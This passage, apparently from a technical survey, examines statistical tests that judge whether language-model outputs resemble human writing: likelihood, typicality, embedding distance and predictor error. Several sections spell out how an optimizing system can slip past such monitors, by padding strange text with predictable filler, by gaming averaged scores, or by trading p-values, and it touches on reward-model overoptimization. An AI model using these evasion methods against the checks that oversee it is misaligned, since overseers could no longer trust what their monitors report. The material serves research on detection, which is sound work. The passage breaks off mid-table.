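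Likelihood did worse on translation. For an English–French model trained on a standard translation dataset, the AUROC was 0.392 for legal text, 0.363 for medical text, 0.359 for subtitles and 0.343 for information technology. The legal result may be partly due to the many words that legal text shared with the training data, since most of the other scores tested also failed on it. Scores based on embeddings did much better in most of the other domains.

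Ren and colleagues tested something slightly different from human support. They scored the model's own outputs to detect unfamiliar inputs, whereas a membership test would score outputs from any source. Their results do show that a model can be confident in what it writes when its input is far from its training data.

### Why a perfect density model is not enough

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue that the problem seen in the image results would remain even if the model matched the true distribution exactly.

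Their argument depends on the difference between probability and density. For continuous data such as idealized images, every exact point has probability zero, so a model outputs a density, which is probability per unit of volume. That volume depends on the coordinates. For example, if a number x is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. If the same number is recorded as z = x², the density is 5 at the point x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9. The first point now looks nine times as "likely" as the second, even though no information has been lost and neither number is any more unusual than before.

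In general, if f is an invertible change of coordinates, the new density is p_X(x) divided by |det ∂f/∂x|, the factor by which f stretches volume near x. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether something counts as an anomaly should not depend on such a change. They then show that density thresholds violate this principle about as badly as possible:

- Replacing each coordinate by its cumulative probability, given the coordinates before it, makes the density 1 everywhere. No threshold can then separate any two points.
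- For nearly any positive score s(x), some change of coordinates makes the density equal to s(x). It is enough to stretch the last coordinate at the rate p_X(x)/s(x), because dividing p_X(x) by this rate leaves s(x).
- In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

Their example is an image of random pixels in which nearly all are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark gray. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. But the black pixels spread over a volume of color space 1,000 times larger than the white ones do, so black and white have the same density, about 0.001. The dark gray has a density of 0.0001, so a threshold between the two densities flags only the gray pixels, which are nearly invisible against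 the black.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem arises even when nobody chooses coordinates to make the test fail, because ordinary image formats already reflect arbitrary decisions about sensors, processing and downsampling. They add that developers seldom justify these decisions as suitable for detecting anomalies.

The argument does not apply to exact support, because a density of zero stays zero under any such change of coordinates. A perfect model could therefore still identify outputs that never occur. Le Lan and Dinh exclude this case by assuming a positive density everywhere, partly because practical models assign some density to everything. They mention concurrent work that assumes instead that normal and anomalous data never overlap, and so attributes the image results to estimation error. Both problems can occur at once when estimating human support, because the models never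 assign zero density and their positive scores need not track what people would consider strange.

### What carries over to text

The formal argument does not apply to text, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. Texts are discrete, so each one has a probability instead of a density. If someone replaces every text with a unique code number, each number has the same probability as its text, so a threshold on total likelihood gives the same results.

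The likelihood of a text still depends on how someone divides the possibilities into outputs. Le Lan and Dinh list tokenization, encoding and the choice of language among the arbitrary decisions that affect probabilities. Suppose people express one idea in 10,000 wordings, each with a probability of one in a billion, and a copyright notice in a single wording with a probability of one in a million. The idea is ten times as common as the notice, but each of its wordings is only a thousandth as likely. A threshold between the two likelihoods would accept the notice and reject every wording of the idea.

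Average scores also depend on the tokenizer. A text with a total log-likelihood of −60 has a perplexity of 20 if it is 20 tokens long and 7.4 if it is 30 tokens long.

The remedy they find most promising is to divide the probability under the reference distribution by the probability under an explicit background distribution. Changing coordinates does not affect this ratio, but using it requires guessing where the anomalies come from. For human support, that means guessing what inhuman text looks like.

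### What the most likely text looks like

High likelihood does not establish that a text belongs to the support, even though a likelihood threshold treats the most likely texts as the safest to accept. To see what highly likely texts look like, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 large continue the openings of web pages using several decoding methods, with 5,000 passages for each. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones, so it finds continuations with a high total likelihood.

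| Source of the continuation | Perplexity | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling without a cutoff | 22.73 | 0.22% |

A continuation counted as a loop if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. In one example, beam search continued a news story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university until the text ended. When the search kept 64 or more partial texts at each step, the most likely continuation it found for that story was empty, as expected when every added token lowers the score.

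A perplexity threshold can correctly reject text sampled from a model's full distribution, which tends to be incoherent and has much higher perplexity than human text. But any upper limit that accepts the average human passage also accepts the average greedily decoded passage, which has much lower perplexity.

Looping text gets a high likelihood because a phrase becomes more probable each time it appears. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Wang and colleagues found the same effect by editing human text. Repeating the last token once raised the perplexity of 70% of their texts, but repeating it nine times did so for only 0.5%. When they repeated the last ten tokens twelve times, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.84.

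It is less clear why human text is so much harder to predict than a loop. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this gap is intrinsic to language, because people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained in the same way are unlikely to close it. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that loops correlate strongly with repetition in the training data, and that making the model attend less to repeated words during training greatly reduces them. This suggests that better training can remove much of the looping. Removing loops would not by itself make the most likely text representative of human writing, since text can be bland without being repetitive.

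### Passing the threshold on purpose

An optimizer can offset improbable text with predictable text. Suppose the limit is a perplexity of 20 and a text contains 100 tokens with a probability of one in 50,000 each, roughly the probability of each token under a uniform distribution over GPT-2's vocabulary. Adding about 300 tokens of looping text at a perplexity of 1.5 brings the average back under the limit. A human would easily spot the padding, but the text passes the test.

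An obvious fix is to require varied vocabulary, and researchers who work on diffusion language models have already tried something similar. These models refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word, and researchers often judge them by the perplexity of their generated text under another model. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) explains that highly repetitive text could earn competitive scores, so the field began to report unigram entropy too, which is high when a text uses many different words about equally often.

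*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes untrained samplers that score well on both perplexity and entropy. One emits the same sequence every time, with a perplexity of 19.6 and an entropy of 5.93, close to the maximum for 400 different tokens. On another corpus, a similar sampler reached a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text from that corpus. A perplexity threshold that accepted the average real text there would also accept the sampler's nonsense.

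Combining scores does not help much when each is an average over many outputs. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that for any two such scores, a system that writes only two different texts can achieve any optimal trade-off between them. In an example from *Open CDLM* (2026), mixing 205 repetitive texts with 307 stitched together from unrelated pieces lowered average perplexity by 25% and changed average entropy by only 0.1%. Testing each text separately makes it harder to exploit averages this way, but it still cannot detect a system that writes the same acceptable page in reply to every prompt.

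A likelihood threshold accepts some texts that look ordinary but are beyond human ability. In the earlier factoring example, the model gives each digit of the correct answer a probability of about 0.1. If each digit is one token, the answer has a perplexity of about 10, which is lower than that of the average human web passage.

### Language drift in reasoning text

A likelihood test is more likely to detect strange text when the starting model assigns that text low probability. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks might produce such text. It rewards a model when an automatic check confirms the final answer, and in its simplest form the reward does not depend on the reasoning the model writes beforehand. The starting model stays fixed, so it can still be used to measure how likely that reasoning is.

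In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study how far this reasoning moves from human language. They define drift as the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, averaged over prompts. They prove that reward training of this kind permits unlimited drift, that training on a fixed set of worked examples does not, and that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach.

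In this direction, the divergence penalizes a model for failing to write what humans write, so a model that gave nearly all its probability to one ordinary solution could have very large drift. In the proof about reward, the best model has infinite drift only because it never gives the wrong answers that humans sometimes give. Sullivan and Koller argue that a change in answers still counts as drift. But a membership test checks whether the model writes things that humans do not, and the theorems don't establish whether it does. The theorems also assume that humans give every string a positive probability, which puts every string inside exact human support.

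Nobody can compute the human distribution, so Sullivan and Koller's experiments measure legibility instead. They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics problems, once with reward and once on worked solutions, with five runs each. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models predicted the original model's answer from the truncated reasoning, without seeing the problem. Sullivan and Koller inferred less drift when the answer was easier to predict.

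For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning from the reward-trained versions was harder to follow, with differences of −0.24 and −0.17 in the area under the legibility curve. For Qwen the difference was 0.02. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. This fits the hypothesis that drift appears when a model has to discover new behavior, but the evidence is limited to three models and one dataset. Legibility is also an imperfect proxy, because reasoning in which the key calculation comes late would score poorly even in normal English.

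The examples of drift are mild. One reward-trained Llama model, given a problem about dog grooming that cost $100, wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" but still reached the correct answer. Another wrote "2 − 25 = 23".

Sullivan and Koller do not report how likely this reasoning is under the starting models, so their results do not show whether a threshold would detect the drift. Related work suggests that likelihood under the starting model rises with training, at least when training mainly strengthens existing abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared a Qwen model's answers to two competition problems before and after reward training, using 16 answers per problem. The trained model's answers had perplexities under the starting model that matched the lower end of the range for the starting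 model's own answers. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tracked likelihood during training on a larger set of problems and found that answers became steadily more likely under the starting model, whether or not they were correct. A threshold calibrated on the starting model's outputs would accept these trained models' outputs more readily than the starting model's own.

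A likelihood threshold might or might not detect the drift in these runs. Llama's reasoning after reward training is full of formulaic sentences beginning "The number of" or "The total number of", and that repetition could improve its score even as the meanings of the words shift. Confusing the price of a dog with the price of grooming changes only a few tokens, and averaging over the whole text would dilute their effect. More severe drift should be easier to detect. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", and a model trained on ordinary text would probably assign low probability to much of it. The missing measurement would be easy to make. The starting model could score the reasoning from every stage of training, using the worked solutions in the mathematics dataset as the reference set.

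## Typical-set tests

A likelihood threshold sets only a minimum, so it accepts looping text that is far more predictable than what people usually write. A typical-set test also sets a maximum, accepting an output only if its log-probability is close to the average for samples from the distribution.

### Why the most probable outcome almost never occurs

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the surprisal of a toss (the negative base-2 logarithm of the outcome's probability) is 0.152 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which has a surprisal of 15.2 bits. Any given sequence with exactly ten tails has a surprisal of 90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.32 = 46.9 bits, so it is about 3.5 billion times less probable. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences and only one with all heads, so 100 tosses have a 13% chance of producing exactly ten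 tails and about one chance in 38,000 of producing all heads.

The average surprisal per toss is the entropy H, here 0.469 bits. The typical set contains every sequence of length N whose own average is within ε of the entropy:

| −(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H | ≤ ε

For 100 tosses and ε = 0.16 bits, the typical set contains the sequences with 5 to 15 tails. They make up about one in four trillion of the possible sequences but have 94% of the probability. The all-heads sequence is excluded because its average surprisal of 0.152 bits per toss is 0.317 bits below the entropy. For any ε > 0, the probability of the typical set exceeds 1 − ε once the number of tosses, N, is large enough.

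Continuous data behave the same way. In a bell-shaped distribution with d independent dimensions, the density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations from it. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a distribution centered on a plain gray image, whose samples never look plain gray. They conjecture that the same effect explains why a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigns high likelihood to images of house numbers but never generates them.

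The typical set and effective support can have no sequences in common. With a floor of one in a million, the coin's effective support contains only the all-heads sequence and the 100 sequences with a single tail. None of these is typical, and together they account for about 0.03% of samples. The typical set describes the coin's usual behavior much better, because membership depends on a score that trillions of other sequences share. Passing the test therefore shows only that ordinary samples often get a similar score.

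### Testing a batch of inputs

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test with three steps:

1. Estimate the entropy by averaging the negative log-likelihood of the training data.
2. Compute the same average for a batch of M new inputs, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
3. Draw many batches of M inputs, with replacement, from data held out of training. Compute the difference for each batch and use the 99th percentile as the cutoff. (This resampling is called the bootstrap.)

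The test is designed to reject about 1% of ordinary batches, and in the experiments it rejected between 0% and 5%. The table shows how often it rejected batches of unfamiliar images. PixelCNN, like Glow, is an image model that computes likelihoods.

| Model and training data | Unfamiliar data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 98% | 100% | 100% |
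| Glow, CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Handwritten digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Printed letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help because averaging over M inputs reduces random variation by a factor of √M, but not when the two kinds of data have the same average, as in the last row. The test also failed with a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, where the average for CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the entropy estimate than the average for new faces. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of batches from the similar CIFAR-100 dataset, even at M = 150.

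A membership test has to judge one output at a time, and pooling outputs would introduce errors. One strange output among 25 moves the average by only a twenty-fifth of its own deviation, and an output that is too predictable can cancel one that is too surprising. A long text partly avoids the need for a batch, since its tokens can serve as the M inputs. But tokens depend on one another, and the theorem covers dependent sequences only under certain conditions. A language model that can end its text does not meet those conditions (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022, *Locally Typical Sampling*).

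For text, the entropy estimate in the first step also matters a lot. Nalisnick and colleagues first estimated it from the model's own samples, but got much better detection when they used the training data. Text sampled from GPT-2 without a cutoff tends to be incoherent, so a test centered on those samples would count incoherent text as typical. The reference set should therefore be human writing, even if a model supplies the scores.

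The test by Nalisnick and colleagues accepts a batch unless there is evidence against it. They say a safety-critical application should instead presume that inputs are unfamiliar until there is evidence that they are familiar. That would require additional data to represent the unfamiliar inputs.

### Looking for leftover patterns

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, propose a test that works on single images. A model predicts each color value from the values before it, and the test examines the prediction errors after scaling them to a common size. If the image comes from the training distribution, these errors should be white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated with one another. For an unfamiliar image, the model leaves structure unexplained, such as the outline of a face. The test measures this structure with the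 Box–Pierce statistic,

Q = d × (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²)

where d is the number of values in the image and ρ_l is the correlation between errors l positions apart. A high Q marks the image as an outlier. For images, Wang and colleagues kept only the correlations between vertically aligned values, which made the test more sensitive.

They compared this test with a likelihood threshold and with a two-sided version that flags images whose likelihood is far above or below the median. The two-sided version is close to a typicality test with a batch size of one. The scores below are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. The first three tests use deep models that generate images value by value, and the last uses a simple linear model.

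| Familiar / unfamiliar images | One-sided likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | White noise | White noise, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / faces | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Faces / CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Faces / house numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet / CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
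| TinyImageNet / house numbers | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

The two-sided test avoids the worst failures of the likelihood threshold, but its scores of 0.55 to 0.93 are too low to make it reliable on single images. The linear model's success suggests that these datasets differ mostly in texture, which makes them a poor check of whether a test responds to what an image shows. Wang and colleagues therefore compared CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 categories that do not overlap with it. With the deep models from the table, the two-sided test scored 0.57 and the white-noise test 0.58. The white-noise test reached 0.84 with a different kind of model, but no test was best in every experiment, and Wang and colleagues suggest designing tests for particular problems.

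Similarly, a statistical test for text may be good at detecting unusual formatting or vocabulary but close to chance at detecting content that no human could have worked out.

### Typicality or model error

Researchers disagree about why two-sided tests work as well as they do. Wang and colleagues favor typicality as the explanation, partly because even the simple linear model assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it was fitted to. This suggests the anomaly is a general property of high-dimensional data rather than a defect of deep networks.

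*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the anomaly to errors in the models. Zhang et al. argue that typicality can explain it only if house numbers are in the support of the distribution of animal and vehicle photographs, and that nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution, even with unlimited samples. They also show that a small error is enough. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 foreign images. Each foreign image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each real one. Yet the average log-likelihood of real images falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83, and 99% of the model's samples are still real images.

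On this view, a two-sided test works because the model's mistaken scores happen to lie far from the usual ones, and there is no special reason to use the typical set as the boundary. Zhang and colleagues make this point with a coin-like example that also works for the 0.9 coin. Replacing one of the ten-tails sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability, so neither size nor total probability is a reason to prefer the typical set.

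For human support, model error is the more important explanation, because a language model gives positive probability to text that no one would write. But looping text shows that typicality also matters. GPT-2 gives loops a very high likelihood but seldom produces one when sampling without a cutoff. People occasionally write loops too, so a test that rejects all loops will sometimes reject human text.

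For continuous data, the re-encoding that Le Lan and Dinh use to argue against density thresholds also makes the typicality test fail. It makes the density the same everywhere, so every point has exactly the average log-density and the test accepts them all.

### Typicality at every word

Meister and colleagues apply typicality to single tokens. They start from research suggesting that speakers avoid words that carry very much or very little information, and they hypothesize that each word in natural text has a surprisal close to the entropy of the next-word distribution at that point. A text is locally typical if every token's surprisal is within ε of that entropy.

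Locally typical sampling is a decoding method that sorts the vocabulary by how far each token's surprisal is from the entropy of the next-token distribution. It then keeps tokens, closest first, until their total probability reaches a chosen level τ.

As evidence for the hypothesis, they show that in human text the differences between surprisal and entropy form a narrow peak near zero. The peak's location is weak evidence, because entropy is the average surprisal, so the differences average zero for any text that the model predicts with accurate probabilities. Its narrowness is more informative. Still, in Garcés Arias and colleagues' data, one human token in 24 had a probability below 0.0003. That is a surprisal of more than 8 in natural-log units (nats), about three times the human average, so a strict limit on every token would reject most long human passages.

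The local rule and the original test give different results for the coin. The surprisal of heads differs from the entropy by 0.317 bits, and that of tails by 2.85 bits. If ε is between these values, the only locally typical sequence is all heads, which the original test with ε = 0.16 rejects. The local rule accepts no sequences if ε is smaller and all of them if it is larger.

Hewitt and colleagues object that locally typical sampling can remove the most probable word. Suppose one word has a probability of 30% and 700 others have 0.1% each. The entropy is about 5.2 nats, while the surprisal is 1.2 nats for the common word and 6.9 for each of the others. The method selects the rare words first because their surprisal is closer to the entropy. At τ = 0.2, it stops after about 200 of them, so a membership test based on it would wrongly reject the word that people would use most often.

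Meister and colleagues used τ = 0.2 for their main story-writing comparison. Human raters scored those stories 4.15 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for top-p stories and 4.12 for human stories, with standard errors of 0.02. But on MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts, the τ = 0.2 stories scored 0.78 and the top-p stories scored 0.95. This could be because each story reads well but the collection leaves out much of what people write. At τ = 0.95, the MAUVE score rose to 0.96.

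Hewitt and colleagues, who tuned τ for MAUVE, found typical sampling slightly worse than top-p on all four GPT-2 models. When prompts ended in a repeated phrase, GPT-2 large kept repeating it in 56% of completions with typical sampling, 47% with top-p and 26% with eta-sampling. They attribute the gap between typical sampling and top-p partly to typical sampling's stricter tuned setting.

### Unusual outputs with typical scores

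A typicality test on one sequence checks only its total log-probability. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, ten tails followed by ninety heads has a negative log-probability of 46.9 bits, exactly 100 times the entropy per toss, so it passes with a deviation of zero. Accepting it once is correct, because the coin is as likely to produce this sequence as any other arrangement of ten tails and ninety heads. But a machine that always printed this sequence would also pass every time.

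Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. For essentially any statistic computed from a single input, some other distributions produce the same values of the statistic as the true distribution, and the test does no better than chance against them. Using the absolute difference from the average does not help, because that difference depends only on the log-likelihood.

For text, an optimizer can offset a strange passage with a predictable one. Suppose a 500-token page must match the human average of 2.73 nats per token, for a total of 1,365 nats. Fifty tokens with a probability of one in 50,000 account for 541 nats. The other 450 must then average 1.83 nats, a perplexity of about 6.2. This is only slightly more predictable than GPT-2's top-k samples, so the rest of the page can be fluent prose. Meister and colleagues argue that natural text would not combine an improbable half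 with a very predictable one. Their local rule would reject this page only if its limit were strict enough to reject much human writing too.

Neither version flags the correct factors of the 600-digit number. With all ten digits equally likely, the entropy and the surprisal of the correct digit are both 2.3 nats at every step, so the answer is perfectly typical at every token.

### Several statistics at once

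Testing more statistics catches more patterns. In the sequence of ten tails followed by ninety heads, neighboring tosses have a correlation of 0.91, while in random tosses the correlation is usually within about 0.2 of zero. This correlation adds about 82 to the Box–Pierce statistic, compared with about 1 for random tosses. Similarly, testing each 50-token stretch of a page would catch 50 strange tokens in a row. But the optimizer could respond by spreading out the strange tokens, with five in each stretch.

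Two methods combine such statistics. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) measures how often values of several summary statistics occur in the training data and flags inputs whose values are rare. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, combine the typicality test with a score test, which measures how sensitive an input's likelihood is to small changes in the model's parameters. For each test they compute a p-value, the share of ordinary inputs with a result at least as extreme. They then combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. If the tests are independent, the result for ordinary inputs follows a known distribution, which is used to set the cutoff.

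The combination detected unfamiliar images more accurately overall, though Bergamin and colleagues note that its power still depends on the kind of unfamiliar data. Under optimization, Fisher's method also means that a high p-value on one test can again offset a low p-value on the other. An output with a p-value of 0.002 fails a single test at the 1% level, but if the optimizer makes the second p-value close to 1, the combined p-value is about 0.014 and the output passes.

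Rejecting an output when it fails any one test would prevent this trade, but it produces more false rejections. If each test rejects 1% of human texts and the tests are independent, ten tests reject about 10% and 100 tests reject 63%. To keep the total near 1% with 100 tests, each may reject only about one human text in 10,000. For a normally distributed statistic, this means moving the cutoff from 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations, which is tolerable. But estimating such an extreme cutoff requires tens of thousands of reference texts of the same kind, and loosening each test lets a search move further from typical human values without being rejected.

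Even a large set of tests would accept the correct factors if every test relied on the model's probabilities, because the model assigns the same probabilities to right and wrong digits. A test that multiplied the two numbers would detect the factors, but only a developer who had thought of factoring would include it.

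## Distance from reference examples in embedding space

Likelihood and typicality tests score a text using a few numbers computed from a model's probabilities. An embedding holds more information. It represents an input or output as a vector of a network's internal activations, often with hundreds or thousands of components. Texts with similar subjects or styles tend to have nearby embeddings, so a membership test can embed a reference set of human outputs and a new output with the same network, then accept the new output if it is close enough to the set. As with a likelihood threshold, the developer can set the distance cutoff so that the test accepts 95% of human outputs outside the reference set.

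### Three ways to measure distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector x is from the mean μ of the reference embeddings, relative to how much those embeddings vary in that direction. Its square is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings. Suppose that embeddings have only two components, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the two have a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean on a map. But D² is 4.2 for (2, 2) and 80 for (2, −2), because reference outputs with a high first component nearly always have a high second one. If the reference embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of them have a D² below 6, so a test with that cutoff accepts (2, 2) and rejects (2, −2).

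Nearest-neighbor distance is the distance to the closest reference embedding, or to the k-th closest. It does not assume that the reference set forms a single cloud. Suppose half of the reference embeddings lie within one unit of (−3, 0) and the other half within one unit of (3, 0), with their mean at (0, 0). D² is zero at the mean, the best possible score, even though every reference embedding is at least two units away. A nearest-neighbor test with a cutoff of 1 correctly rejects that point. However, an unusual human output may have no close neighbors in a small reference set.

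Predictor error is a less direct measure of distance from the reference set. A developer takes a fixed target network T, trains a predictor P to reproduce T's outputs on the reference set, and scores a new output by ‖P(x) − T(x)‖². The predictor should be accurate near its training data and inaccurate elsewhere. For example, suppose every reference embedding (a, b) has b = 0 and the target is T(a, b) = 2a + 3b. The predictor learns the coefficient of a, but its coefficient for b keeps its initial value, say zero. The error is then 36 at (1, 2) but zero at (1000, 0), even if no reference output is within 900 units of that point.

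*Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) uses predictor error as an explicit estimate of the support of an expert's actions. The paper shows that in an idealized version, every point in the support has zero error, but a point with zero error may still lie outside the support. Averaging over several random targets makes such false positives less likely. The paper also notes that if an expert acts randomly, the support may include every action in every situation, which would make even a perfect estimate useless. Much human behavior is like this, which is another reason to estimate effective support instead.

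### Embeddings compared with perplexity

Ren and colleagues tried embeddings on the summarization model whose perplexity had made CNN and Daily Mail documents look more familiar than BBC ones. They averaged the model's final-layer vectors over a document's tokens to get an input embedding, and over its summary's tokens to get an output embedding. They fitted one bell-shaped distribution to the input embeddings of 10,000 training documents and another to the output embeddings of the matching human-written summaries.

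They also tested a relative Mahalanobis score, RMD(x) = D²(x) − D₀²(x), where D₀ is the distance to a background distribution fitted to general web text. For outputs, the background is fitted to the model's own summaries of web pages. Apart from constants, D² is −2 times the log of a Gaussian density, so the relative score amounts to a log-ratio of two densities, which is the kind of comparison Le Lan and Dinh recommended. The table shows the AUROC of each score.

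| Source of the documents | Input D² | Input relative | Output D² | Output relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| 38 other news publishers | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Forum discussions | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Informal Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

All four scores beat perplexity on every source, by the widest margin on CNN and Daily Mail. In translation, the relative output score reached 0.845 on medical text, 0.951 on information technology and 0.959 on subtitles, all domains where perplexity was worse than chance. On legal text it reached only 0.355.

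Ren and colleagues then used the scores for selective generation, in which a system withholds outputs that are likely to be poor. Human raters graded 100 summaries from each of four sources, and Kendall's τ measured how well each score's ranking matched the raters' (1 means the same order, 0 no relationship). Among BBC summaries, τ was 0.256 for perplexity and only 0.053 for the relative output score. With all four sources pooled, τ was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the relative score and 0.415 for the sum of the two scores' percentile ranks. Distance was a good indicator of the kind of document a summary came from, but it was almost no help in telling good BBC summaries from bad ones. When the system withheld summaries in order of the combined score, it withheld those of Reddit stories and chats first.

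### Averages, length and spread

Averaging a text's token vectors can remove the information that distinguishes abnormal texts from normal ones. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give a two-token example in *AP-OOD*. Normal texts have one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while abnormal texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

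The method learns directions w and, for each, gives more weight to tokens whose vectors point the same way. With w = (1, 1), nearly all the weight in a normal text goes to the token at (1, 1), so the weighted average has a dot product of about 2 with w. In an abnormal text, both tokens have a dot product of zero with w, so their weighted average does too.

They tested this on the BBC summarization task, setting each cutoff to accept 95% of BBC examples. The table shows the percentage of summaries from other sources that each output score wrongly accepted.

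| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 publishers | Reddit | Chats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 78 | 79 | 48 | 47 | 63 |
| Mahalanobis | 89 | 49 | 12 | 15 | 42 |
| Nearest neighbor | 73 | 54 | 17 | 11 | 39 |
| AP-OOD | 30 | 28 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

On CNN and Daily Mail, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.627 in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, much lower than the 0.944 in Ren and colleagues' experiment. The reference sets may explain part of the gap, though other differences in setup could also matter. Ren and colleagues fitted their distribution to summaries written by people, whereas Hofmann and colleagues embedded summaries generated by the model.

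Text length can make a score look better than it is. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) adapted several published scores to a small language model. One separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 among messages of similar length.

Saghir also found that distance can rank texts backward. The test used Mahalanobis distance on nine features that describe how the model's activations change across its layers, with ordinary posts as the reference set. On hate speech the AUROC was 0.444, which means that a hateful post was closer to the reference set than an ordinary post slightly more than half the time. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples reached 0.644 on the same features, so they did contain useful information.

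A group's average D² is the squared distance from its center to the reference mean, plus a term for how widely its members spread around that center. With nine standardized features, the reference group's average is about 9. If another group's center is 1.5 units from the reference mean and its variance is half the reference group's in every direction, its average is 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75. Its members then look more typical than the reference outputs, even though their center is away from the reference mean.

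The same reversal occurred with irony in tweets, where a nearest-neighbor score also reversed. However, distance worked well on spam and on attempts to bypass a chatbot's restrictions, and ten earlier evaluations showed no clear reversal.

Machine texts may well lie closer together in embedding space than human texts do. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured cosine distance, which is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 2 for opposite ones. In one dataset, the average distance was 0.30 among machine texts, 0.47 among human texts and 1.60 between the groups, so the encoder separated them well. In a second dataset, with text altered to evade detection, the average was 0.19 among machine texts, 0.87 among human texts and 0.79 between the groups, so a human text was closer, on average, to machine text than to another human text.

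Zeng and colleagues therefore use machine text as the reference set and treat human writing as the outliers. A test of human support has to use human writing as the reference set instead. But a region wide enough to cover the human writing in the second dataset would probably also contain much of the machine text.

### Subtracting the distance from a reward

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested predictor error under selection. They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and used best-of-N with a reward model, a network that estimates how much people would like an answer. As N grows, this kind of search increasingly finds answers that the reward model overrates. Their remedy, which they call caution, has three steps:

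1. Freeze the reward model and take the activations of its tenth layer, T(x, y), for a problem x and an answer y.
2. Sample ordinary answers from the language model on training problems, and train a predictor P to reproduce T on them.
3. For each new candidate, compute α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖², and choose the candidate with the highest r(x, y) − λα(x, y), where r is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

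The training problems all came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
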